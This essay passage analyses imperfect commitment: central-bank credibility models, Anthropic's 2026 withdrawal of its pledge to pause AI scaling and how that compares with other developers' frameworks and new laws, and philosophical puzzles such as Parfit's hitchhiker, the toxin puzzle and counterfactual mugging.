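| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | None | 12.50 |
| 50% | 2.22 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 11.11 |
| 80% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.04 | 10.42 |
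| 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The bank's loss always lies between its losses under full commitment and under discretion, and a promise that it keeps half the time achieves slightly more than half of the possible gain. But its actions can be more extreme than in either case. If a bank with a 50% chance of keeping its promise does keep it, the slump next year is deeper than it would be under full commitment or discretion. People discount the promise, so the bank has more inflation to fight and promises a deeper slump.

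In *How Credible Is the Federal Reserve?*, Debortoli and Lakdawala (2016) find a similar pattern in the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was bringing inflation down under Paul Volcker. Interest rates stayed higher than their model predicts under either full commitment or discretion. The risk that the Federal Reserve would abandon the effort kept expected inflation high, so it had to set higher rates than it would have under full commitment. Under discretion, it would have kept rates lower because it would have had no earlier promise of high rates to honor.

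### How much of the gain survives

Schaumburg and Tambalotti found that fairly unreliable promises achieve most of what perfect ones would. In the main version of their model, a central bank whose plans last six quarters on average gets 75% of the gain from full commitment. This result depends heavily on the weight the bank puts on output, which is 0.048 in the main version, compared with 1 for inflation. With equal weights, plans have to last more than three times as long to achieve the same share.

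Debortoli, Maih and Nunes (2014) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Macroeconomic Models*, using a larger and more realistic model of the US economy. In their model, a central bank with low credibility gains little from a partial improvement, while a highly credible one loses a lot if its credibility falls slightly.

Debortoli and Lakdawala fitted a similar model to US data from 1966 to 2012. They estimated that the Federal Reserve had an 81% chance of keeping its plan from one quarter to the next, with a likely range of 78% to 85%. It therefore made a new plan about every five quarters. They express the resulting loss as the permanent rise in inflation that would be equally harmful. This is 1.09 percentage points at the estimated credibility and 1.21 under discretion, so the bank achieved only about a tenth of the possible reduction. The measure makes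 the gain look smaller than Schaumburg and Tambalotti's would, because it appears to rise with the square root of the loss. Converted to their scale, the share is about 19%:

| Model | Chance of keeping the plan each quarter | Average life of a plan | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaumburg and Tambalotti, low weight on output | 83% | 6 quarters | 75% |
| | 93% | 14 quarters | 90% |
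| Schaumburg and Tambalotti, equal weights | 88% | 8 quarters | 50% |
| | 95% | 19 quarters | 75% |
| Debortoli and Lakdawala | 81% | 5 quarters | About 19% |

The timing of the promised slump may explain part of the disagreement. In Debortoli and colleagues' model, the bank promises a long slump when wages jump for reasons unrelated to productivity. Its temptation to abandon the plan peaks about nine quarters later. A plan with an 81% chance of surviving each quarter has only a 15% chance of lasting that long, so people have little reason to act on the distant part of the promise.

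In the same model, the bank can deal with changes in government spending, productivity and demand almost equally well at any level of credibility, because these don't force it to trade inflation against output. Commitment matters mainly when wages or prices rise independently of these changes. A more credible bank then keeps inflation more stable but lets output vary more, because people believe it when it promises a slump.

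Debortoli and Lakdawala's simulations suggest that full commitment would not have prevented the high US inflation of the 1970s either, though it would have made inflation lower. A central bank with no commitment at all may still do much worse than one that sticks to an inflation target. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, finds that the loss is large.

Debortoli and Lakdawala also tried to identify when the Federal Reserve had dropped its plans. The most likely dates are late 1969 (just before Arthur Burns became chairman), the third quarter of 1980, the fourth quarter of 1984, the third quarter of 1989 and the fourth quarter of 2008. Some of these coincide with known changes in how the bank operated, such as its large bond purchases in the financial crisis. The dates are tentative because in calm periods a new plan looks almost the same as the old one.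 For most quarters, the estimated probability that the bank dropped its plan is about 20%, which is the average.

### What the public knows

In these models, the central bank regularly breaks promises without systematically fooling anyone. If the bank in the two-year example has a 50% chance of keeping its promise, people expect inflation to be 0.56 points below target next year. Actual inflation is either 1.11 points below target or exactly on target, so their forecast is correct on average even though it misses each time. A company that openly reserves the right to amend a promise is in a similar position if its audience judges the odds correctly.

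The bank's promise therefore isn't illusory, since neither the bank nor the public treats it as certain. A weak power to commit also can't hurt the bank in the example, because the bank is free to promise nothing. The firm that had to choose between the middle and split sets lacked that freedom. It was also hurt by what the follower *would* have believed if the firm had chosen the split set. The firm never chose that set, so the follower never found out whether the belief was right.

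The bank can lose if it misjudges its own reliability. Suppose it is sure that it will keep its promise, but the public knows that it will certainly give in next year. The bank holds output only 2 points below normal this year, expecting the promise to keep inflation to 2 points too high. People ignore the promise, so inflation is 3 points too high and the loss is 13. With no promise, the bank would have cut output further and lost 12.5.

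A bank also does worse when people trust it less than they should. If it always keeps its promises but people give it only a 50% chance of doing so, its lowest possible loss is 11.76. A bank that really does keep only half its promises can get its loss down to 11.11. The more reliable bank does worse because it always goes through with a slump that people thought only 50% likely. Schaumburg and Tambalotti suggest that Volcker accepted a painful recession to earn the Federal Reserve a better reputation for the next crisis. Their model cannot show whether this was worthwhile, because the public in it already knows how reliable the bank is and so learns nothing from watching it.

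## An AI developer's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, promised in September 2023 to stop building more powerful models whenever it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, arguing that one company should not bind itself to stop while others carry on. Its board could always have withdrawn it, much as a central bank can replace an old plan. But in the central-bank models the public knows how reliable the bank is, whereas many people seem to have thought Anthropic's promise was firmer than it was.

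### What the company promised

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how much harm they might do, and each higher level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the requirements for the level it was reaching.

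Anthropic promised to test a model whenever its effective compute, a measure of training effort that accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to warn staff before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, staff would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had not, they would resume only once the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was an attempt to make itself keep the commitment by reducing G, the gain from breaking it.

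Anthropic gave no outsider the power to enforce any of this. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, as long as the company published each change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. The one major exception it described was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial rival would hardly have qualified. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic also said it would not treat its own dangerous models as acceptable just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

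### How the exception became the rule

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. In a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic did not list this clause among the version's most notable changes. Version 2.1 (2025) kept the footnote but still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

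Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, reversed the default:

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it lacked the next level's safeguards | It might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Whenever it lacked the security a new model required | It might lower its safeguards if a rival's were inadequate |
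| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if it had a clear lead, or if all its close rivals had strong safeguards | It would match close rivals' strong safeguards, and try to match any much better measure that cost it no more |

The two cases for delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could, for example, compress two years of AI progress into one. If a rival adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it, but would not necessarily delay a model to do so. It also promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections. It moved the more demanding measures, which it said it could not commit to following alone, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

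The company replaced its promise to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports every three to six months. The roadmap sets public goals that the company explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve it. According to Anthropic (2026), the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The company was already free to pause before it promised anything, so keeping that freedom is not a commitment.

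### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show the risk was high either. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the higher safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The company cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

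Anthropic's main argument in the new policy is about rivals. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the company argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME*, Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This claim is stronger than the claim that a lone pause would achieve little. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19% if both go ahead and 10% if one pauses. For the pause to make the world *less* safe, it would have to push the other developer's risk above 19%. That could happen if the paused company's research had been making everyone safer, or if its customers and influence passed to someone more reckless. Anthropic did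 not estimate either effect when it announced the change.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to prepare the necessary protection by then without pausing, potentially for several years, or doing something equally burdensome. He thought such a pause would be a mistake unless the rest of the industry joined, and that outsiders would probably see it as crying wolf. He also said that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that the change was mainly meant to fix flaws in the policy's design. One flaw was that staff had reason to avoid declaring a model dangerous if doing so would trigger a very burdensome response.

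### Did Anthropic break its word?

The case for calling this a broken commitment rests on what the company told people. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in response to the British government, described the policy as unilateral and the promise to pause as perhaps its most notable aspect. The company had also warned of a "race to the bottom" in the 2023 policy, so it had good reason to expect the pressure from rivals that made pausing difficult. A commitment that gives way to the pressure it was meant to withstand has failed, even if its maker follows the correct procedure for withdrawing it.

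Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had promised a policy, and policies change. It wrote in 2023 that it would probably amend this one, and it published the amendment with its reasons. Karnofsky said he had always thought of the original as a first version and was frustrated that people treated it as a "sacred cow". Anthropic also changed the rule in February 2026, when no pause was due, rather than ignoring it after reaching the higher levels. Anthropic's board could change the policy, but Karnofsky conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to the mast, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

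A third view is that the promise was always conditional on what rivals did. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies. In 2023 METR suggested that developers include an escape clause for cases where others rushed ahead, and Anthropic's 2024 footnote closely resembles that clause. But the company did not invoke the footnote. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". By its own account, it withdrew the promise because it expected that situation to arise.

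That makes the conditional reading the least convincing of the three. "Openly amendable policy" accurately describes the procedure, but Anthropic also created an expectation that it did not correct, which makes "broken commitment" accurate too. The promise was also illusory in the sense used here, because the company built safeguards and sought support on the basis of it, then abandoned it in circumstances it had good reason to expect.

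The best-known public attack came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and people who want faster AI development. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center specifically cited the decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length, but it fits the 2024 footnote better.

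### Similar clauses at other companies

Other developers had reserved the same freedom. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones.

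OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of these, because outsiders can usually see whether a rival has released a system. Anthropic's 2024 footnote also covered a rival that was "on track to" pass a threshold, which would be much harder for outsiders to check. In every case, the company that wants relief from its promise decides whether the condition has been met. If several developers have such clauses, a single careless company can free all the others from their promises.

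### What laws and accords add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. Large AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law penalizes secretly breaking a promise but does little to prevent a company from openly withdrawing one. Anthropic's February announcement would probably have met the publication requirement, though the company handles its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

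New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its share offering. A $1 million fine is about 0.001% of that, so bad publicity would probably deter a company more than the fine. Anthropic now wants stricter laws. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

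The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might expose a company that ignored its own rules, but the steps reported so far do not include a duty to pause. A company that withdrew from the accord would mainly risk its reputation and its standing with the administration.

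### Who relied on the promise, and what its withdrawal cost

Several groups had reason to rely on the promise. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it, some investors and customers may have preferred a company that had made it, and officials may have felt less need to legislate. Other developers copied the policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks. Nobody seems to have measured how many people acted differently because of the pause clause itself.

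The clearest loss is credibility. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered AI companies' safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described such a retreat in July, but the other companies faced the same competition as Anthropic and might have retreated anyway. The size of the share offering shows that investors still backed Anthropic.

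Williams and Freund were less troubled than others by the loss of the pause commitment because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise that the company would not have kept. But they also point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while the company carries on will not get the same reaction.

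The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and Karnofsky believes that without something very like the policy, the company would not have made its models as resistant to attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons. He is unsure whether this was worth the effort. The requirement worked at a level the company could reach with reasonable effort, much as Li's borrower with few assets could still credibly promise a modest rate of interest. Anthropic gave up the more ambitious part of the promise, which covered models that did not yet exist.

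## A promise to someone who can predict whether you will keep it

People who relied on Anthropic's promise could only guess whether the company would keep it. Philosophers have also studied promises to a predictor, a party that forecasts an agent's later choice and acts on the forecast. In their best-known example, a traveler stuck in the desert offers to pay a driver when they reach town if he gives her a ride. The driver will take her only if he expects her to pay. Once they arrive, he cannot make her pay, so a selfish traveler would keep her money. If she knows she would do this and the driver can tell, he leaves her in the desert, although both would have gained from the deal.

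### The stranded traveler

The example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and his own version is mild. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he promises a passing stranger a large reward for driving him home. He supposes that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and that a blush or his tone of voice always gives away his lies. He knows he would break the promise, so he can't make it convincingly, and he spends the night in the desert. He would have done better if he were trustworthy, even though he would then pay the reward after the ride, when paying is a pure loss.

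Later writers made the ride a matter of life and death and named the problem "Parfit's hitchhiker". In the version that Academian and Heighn, in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, quote, the fare is $100. Suppose that rescue is worth 10,000 to the traveler and the fare is 100. The driver forecasts what she will do in town, and his forecast is right with probability *a*, whether or not she is someone who pays. A payer gets the ride when he is right, for an average of 9,900*a*. A non-payer gets it only when he is wrong, for an average of 10,000(1 − *a*). Payers therefore do better if

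9,900*a* > 10,000(1 − *a*),

which holds when *a* is above about 0.5025.

| Driver's accuracy | Average for a payer | Average for a non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| 50.25% | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| 70% | 6,930 | 3,000 |
| 99% | 9,801 | 100 |

The driver's predictions only have to be slightly better than a coin toss, because the fare is so small compared with the value of the ride. If the fare were 5,000, the driver would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time.

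None of this gives the traveler a reason to pay once she is in town. She gains 100 by not paying and loses nothing, so her promise fails the basic test for a binding commitment.

### Reading sincerity and reading conduct

The calculation assumes that the driver forecasts what the traveler will do. But the traveler's blush or tone of voice reveals only what she believes and intends as she speaks. She might sincerely mean to pay and then change her mind at the cash machine. Parfit, who casts himself as the traveler, rules this out by assuming that he would not believe himself trustworthy unless he were.

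Other versions of the story blur the difference. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lets the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy but soon treats her as predicting whether the traveler will pay. Yudkowsky is more careful in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, where the driver also asks whether the traveler is trying to think one thing now, knowing that she will probably think something else in the city. That question would expose a traveler who suspects she will change her mind, but not one who has fooled herself completely.

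Suppose the driver is right 75% of the time, either about her sincerity or about her conduct. (That is a realistic figure for sincerity, since Wapner (2024) puts the accuracy of current lie detection at between 70% and 80%.) The average results are:

| Traveler | Driver reads sincerity | Driver reads conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Means to pay, and pays | 7,425 | 7,425 |
| Means to pay, but defects in town | 7,500 | 2,500 |
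| Never means to pay | 2,500 | 2,500 |

The traveler who sincerely means to pay but then doesn't has an illusory precommitment. If the driver judges her by her sincerity, it earns her three times as much as lying would, and slightly more than a real commitment. The driver loses out, because he gave her a ride for nothing. If many travelers behaved this way, drivers would learn that sincerity doesn't reliably predict payment, and might leave honest people behind too. If the driver instead predicts what she will actually do, her sincerity earns her nothing.

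### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a reward that depends entirely on a present state of mind. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before you would drink it.

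The offer is harder to accept than it seems. If you plan to take the money and pour the toxin away, you do not intend to drink it, and the scanner will show this. So you might decide that you really will have to drink it. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Knowing this tonight, you again expect not to drink. You could solve the problem by arranging to forfeit your fortune to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids such outside incentives. It also forbids hiring a hypnotist or making yourself forget the relevant facts.

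Gregory Kavka concluded that people's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. You have a strong reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, so you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. Kavka made an exception for people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves.

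His explanation is plausible for someone who can predict what she will think tomorrow, but it applies less well to someone who can't. A person who wrongly believes that she always finishes what she starts could intend at midnight to drink the toxin, pass the scan, and find the next afternoon that she would rather not. Many of the Philippine savers who never made a second deposit presumably meant to make one. Kavka's contract bars people from deliberately causing such a mistake, but it doesn't disqualify someone who makes it honestly, who would get the million without the illness.

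The toxin puzzle therefore differs from the version of the hitchhiker problem in which the driver predicts what the traveler will do. Someone can be paid because a perfect scanner detected an intention to drink the toxin, and then never drink it. A perfect driver would never rescue a traveler who was not going to pay.

### Could it be rational to pay?

The traveler would have no difficulty if she thought it rational to pay in town. David Gauthier defends this view in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbor's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, cares nothing for his neighbor, and will gain nothing by returning the help. His neighbor is a good judge of sincerity and can tell that the farmer would not return it, so each harvests alone.

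Gauthier argues that the farmer has judged his options too narrowly and should compare whole courses of action, from the assurance he gives now to what he does after his own harvest. The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance, accept the help and then leave for Florida. Gauthier accepts that a person can do this but denies that a person can choose it, because choosing to give a sincere assurance involves intending to honor it. The best course the farmer can choose is to give the assurance and keep it, and Gauthier thinks that is reason enough to help his neighbor when the time comes. By the same reasoning, the traveler should pay her fare and the billionaire's guest should drink the toxin.

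One might object that the farmer could accept this reason now and give it less weight later. Gauthier replies that a farmer who foresaw the change could not be sincere now. This reply works against a farmer who plans to defect, but it less clearly gives a farmer who has already received the help a reason to return it.

Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion in his theory of resolute choice, which compares three kinds of chooser. A "myopic" chooser adopts the plan that looks best and drops it when another option looks better, which makes her plan an illusory precommitment. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees this and considers only plans that she will want to carry out at every step. If the driver could predict her conduct perfectly, she would give up almost 9,900 for a contract that forced her to pay the fare. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan to pay and treats it as settling what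 she does in town, so she gets the same ride without giving up anything for a contract.

McClennen's argument shows that resoluteness is valuable, but a person cannot become resolute just by seeing its value. The evidence on whether people can be resolute is mixed. Few people keep their New Year's resolutions. Most of the Zimbabwean winners who could have secretly left their sharing groups did stay, but they may have stayed out of affection or guilt rather than resoluteness.

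Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best effects. Under evidential decision theory, she picks the act that would be the best news about her situation. Neither favors paying in town, because she already knows that she has been rescued. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that she instead ask what would follow if her way of making decisions produced a different answer. The driver's forecast depends on that answer too, so if it were to refuse, the driver would have predicted this and left her in the desert. She therefore pays, as an updateless agent would.

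Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. They compare the hitchhiker with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes, although the payoffs have the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to how vividly each story describes the money or the danger, or to the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer. But those overtones may be a good reason to treat the cases differently, because the hitchhiker made a promise to someone who helped her, while the agent promised the predictor nothing.

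### When to reopen the question

Michael Bratman also thinks that people should often stick to their plans, but he makes this depend on whether they will be glad afterwards that they did. Someone who resolves to stop after one glass of wine will probably be glad the next morning. Someone who drinks the toxin will wish that she had poured it away, because the money was already hers. A traveler who cares only about money will likewise regret paying the fare. On Bratman's account, it is reasonable for her to abandon her plan to pay once she reaches town, so in the desert she cannot count on keeping it.

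Richard Holton's defense of willpower also fits this case poorly. He thinks it can be reasonable not to reconsider a resolution when temptation is likely to distort one's judgement. The traveler's judgement isn't distorted in town, where she sees what she could already see in the desert, that paying will gain her nothing. A habit of not reconsidering promises might still lead her to pay, and a driver who predicts conduct would count that in her favor. But the habit works only if the question of whether she will pay doesn't come up, and Yudkowsky's driver raises it before she gets into the car.

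### Rational irrationality

Parfit accepts that the traveler should make herself trustworthy if she can, but he denies that this makes paying rational in terms of her own interests. He illustrates the difference with a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

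Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behavior is useful because it convinces the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning his manuscripts would then achieve nothing, yet on Gauthier's view it would still be rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

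Parfit's other example involves two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition that had failed to make their lives go better. Parfit answers that even if the disposition had been worthwhile overall because it had saved the man's life earlier, it would still be absurd to die for a coconut.

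Parfit draws a similar conclusion about promises. Being trustworthy benefits people while they are negotiating an agreement, but it may not benefit them when they have to keep it. This is a strong objection to Gauthier's claim that a useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational. It matters less to the traveler, because the driver cares whether she will pay, not whether paying is rational. Parfit and Gauthier agree that she should become someone who will pay, though Gauthier thinks this may be harder for a person who regards paying as irrational.

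### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Some agents may be unable to influence their own later choices. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) argue in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that such an agent can come to ruin without making any mistake. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

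In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) assigns numerical values to the example. The first piece, half the apple, is worth ½ to Eve, the next is worth ¼, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking each one, since a single piece never makes the difference between taking finitely many and infinitely many. If her choices do not influence each other, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas stopping after ten pieces would have given her almost 1.

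Announcing at the start that she will take a million pieces and then stop does not help Eve if she can revise the plan. After the millionth piece, she has as good a reason to take the next one as she had before. Even a fairly strong commitment would fail. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that if she had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later offer, she would be certain to give in infinitely often. Eve gains nothing from a resolve that almost always holds, although the central bank in the two-year example gained something from a promise it kept half the time.

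Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". A defender of causal decision theory could likewise say that the traveler reasons correctly both in the desert and in town, and dies because she cannot bind herself.

Meacham rejects this defense. An agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different decision, which means the defense shows only that Eve would have been fine in some other situation. It would work if no theory of rational choice could save her without binding, but some can. Meacham constructs one, "committal decision theory", under which an agent does what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, judged by her initial beliefs and values. Under this theory, Eve takes a large but finite number of pieces, and the traveler pays if the driver's forecast depends on her strategy.

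Meacham is right that the losses of people who follow a theory count against it, whether or not they can bind themselves. But his alternative, committal decision theory, has a weakness that he mentions only in a footnote. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but will probably drink if she goes. An evening there is worth 10 to her if she doesn't drink and −100 if she does, and staying at home is worth 0. If the chance that she will drink is 70%, going is worth −67 on average. Committal decision theory still recommends going, because it ranks strategies as though she will follow them, and the best strategy is to go and not drink.

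Paul Bartha, John Barker and Alan Hájek draw a different lesson in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone could exploit them through a series of individually attractive trades. Eve can be exploited this way, although nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that arguments of this kind are invalid if binding and the other proposed solutions fail.

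### Is it worth deceiving oneself?

An illusory precommitment can benefit the agent if the other party rewards sincerity, so a person might want to acquire one, but she could not do so simply by deciding to. Parfit imagines people paying hypnotists to change their beliefs, and notes that the hypnotists would also have to make them forget the treatment. If the traveler remembered why she was sure she would pay, she would have little reason to keep believing it. She might also find it hard to repeat the trick, because after defecting once she would have evidence against her own sincerity.

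Even if self-deception had no drawbacks of its own, it would seldom be better than a real commitment. If the driver reads conduct with probability *p* and sincerity otherwise, and is right 75% of the time either way, a self-deceived traveler averages 7,500 − 5,000*p*. A traveler who really will pay averages 7,425, which is better once *p* exceeds 1.5%. Compared with the self-deceived traveler, she averages 75 less if the driver reads sincerity and 4,925 more if he reads conduct.

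Self-deception can leave a traveler worse off than having no resolve at all if she has other choices to make. Without such choices, she does at least as well as the traveler who never means to pay, who averages 2,500 with either driver. Suppose, though, that she could walk to a road where she has an even chance of rescue, worth 5,000 on average. If she believes that she will pay and knows that the driver reads conduct, she expects 7,425 from waiting for him, so she waits, but she actually averages 2,500. A traveler who knew that she would defect would walk and average 5,000.

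Another danger is that the resolve will turn out to be real. Someone who talks herself into intending to drink the toxin may actually drink it, but she would be ill for only a day and would still have her million. The man on the island risks much more. If he makes himself ignore threats, expecting to change his mind when it matters, he may find he can't hand over the coconut.

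## The resolve to ignore a coin toss, and acausal trade

The stranded traveler has already had her ride when she has to pay for it. In a related puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a person is asked to pay after losing a coin toss, when she has received nothing and never will. Before the toss, she would have wanted to be someone who pays. Acausal trade, which is cooperation between parties that cannot communicate or affect each other, can require the same sacrifice.

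### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov described the puzzle in 2009. An honest predictor, usually called Omega, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the money. You will never meet it again, and paying will bring you nothing.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Like the driver in the desert, Omega doesn't need to be infallible. If its forecasts are right with probability *a*, a payer averages 5,000*a* − 50 and a refuser averages 5,000(1 − *a*), so paying is the better policy when *a* exceeds 0.505.

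The traveler who pays her driver is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, points out that in the coin toss the benefit goes to a different possible self who would have seen heads. The person who sees tails bears the whole cost.

The article also mentions a card game that the researcher Scott Garrabrant prefers to Omega's offer, because the offer feels like a trick. You draw a high or a low card, with equal chances, and may show it to an opponent. The opponent then states the probability *p* that the card is high, and you lose *p*² dollars. Suppose the opponent knows your policy and always gives an accurate estimate. If you hide every card, the estimate is 50% and you lose 25 cents each time. If you show only your low cards, you lose nothing on those, but the opponent will realize that any hidden card is high,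 so you lose a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. A player holding a low card must therefore give up 25 cents to reduce what she would have lost with a high one.

### What a shaky resolve is worth

In Nesov's version, nobody can prepare, because Omega explains the game only after the toss. Suppose instead that a woman hears about it beforehand, and that Omega predicts what she will actually do. She could sign a contract to forfeit money if she refuses to pay on tails. The forfeit has to be at least $100, or she will still prefer to refuse. She could also rely on willpower. The table shows how some of her options turn out:

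| Preparation before the toss | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and she would refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A contract to forfeit $1,000, so she would pay | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| A contract to forfeit $60, so she would refuse | −60 | 0 | −30 |
| $40 spent on training her willpower, but she would still refuse | −40 | −40 | −40 |
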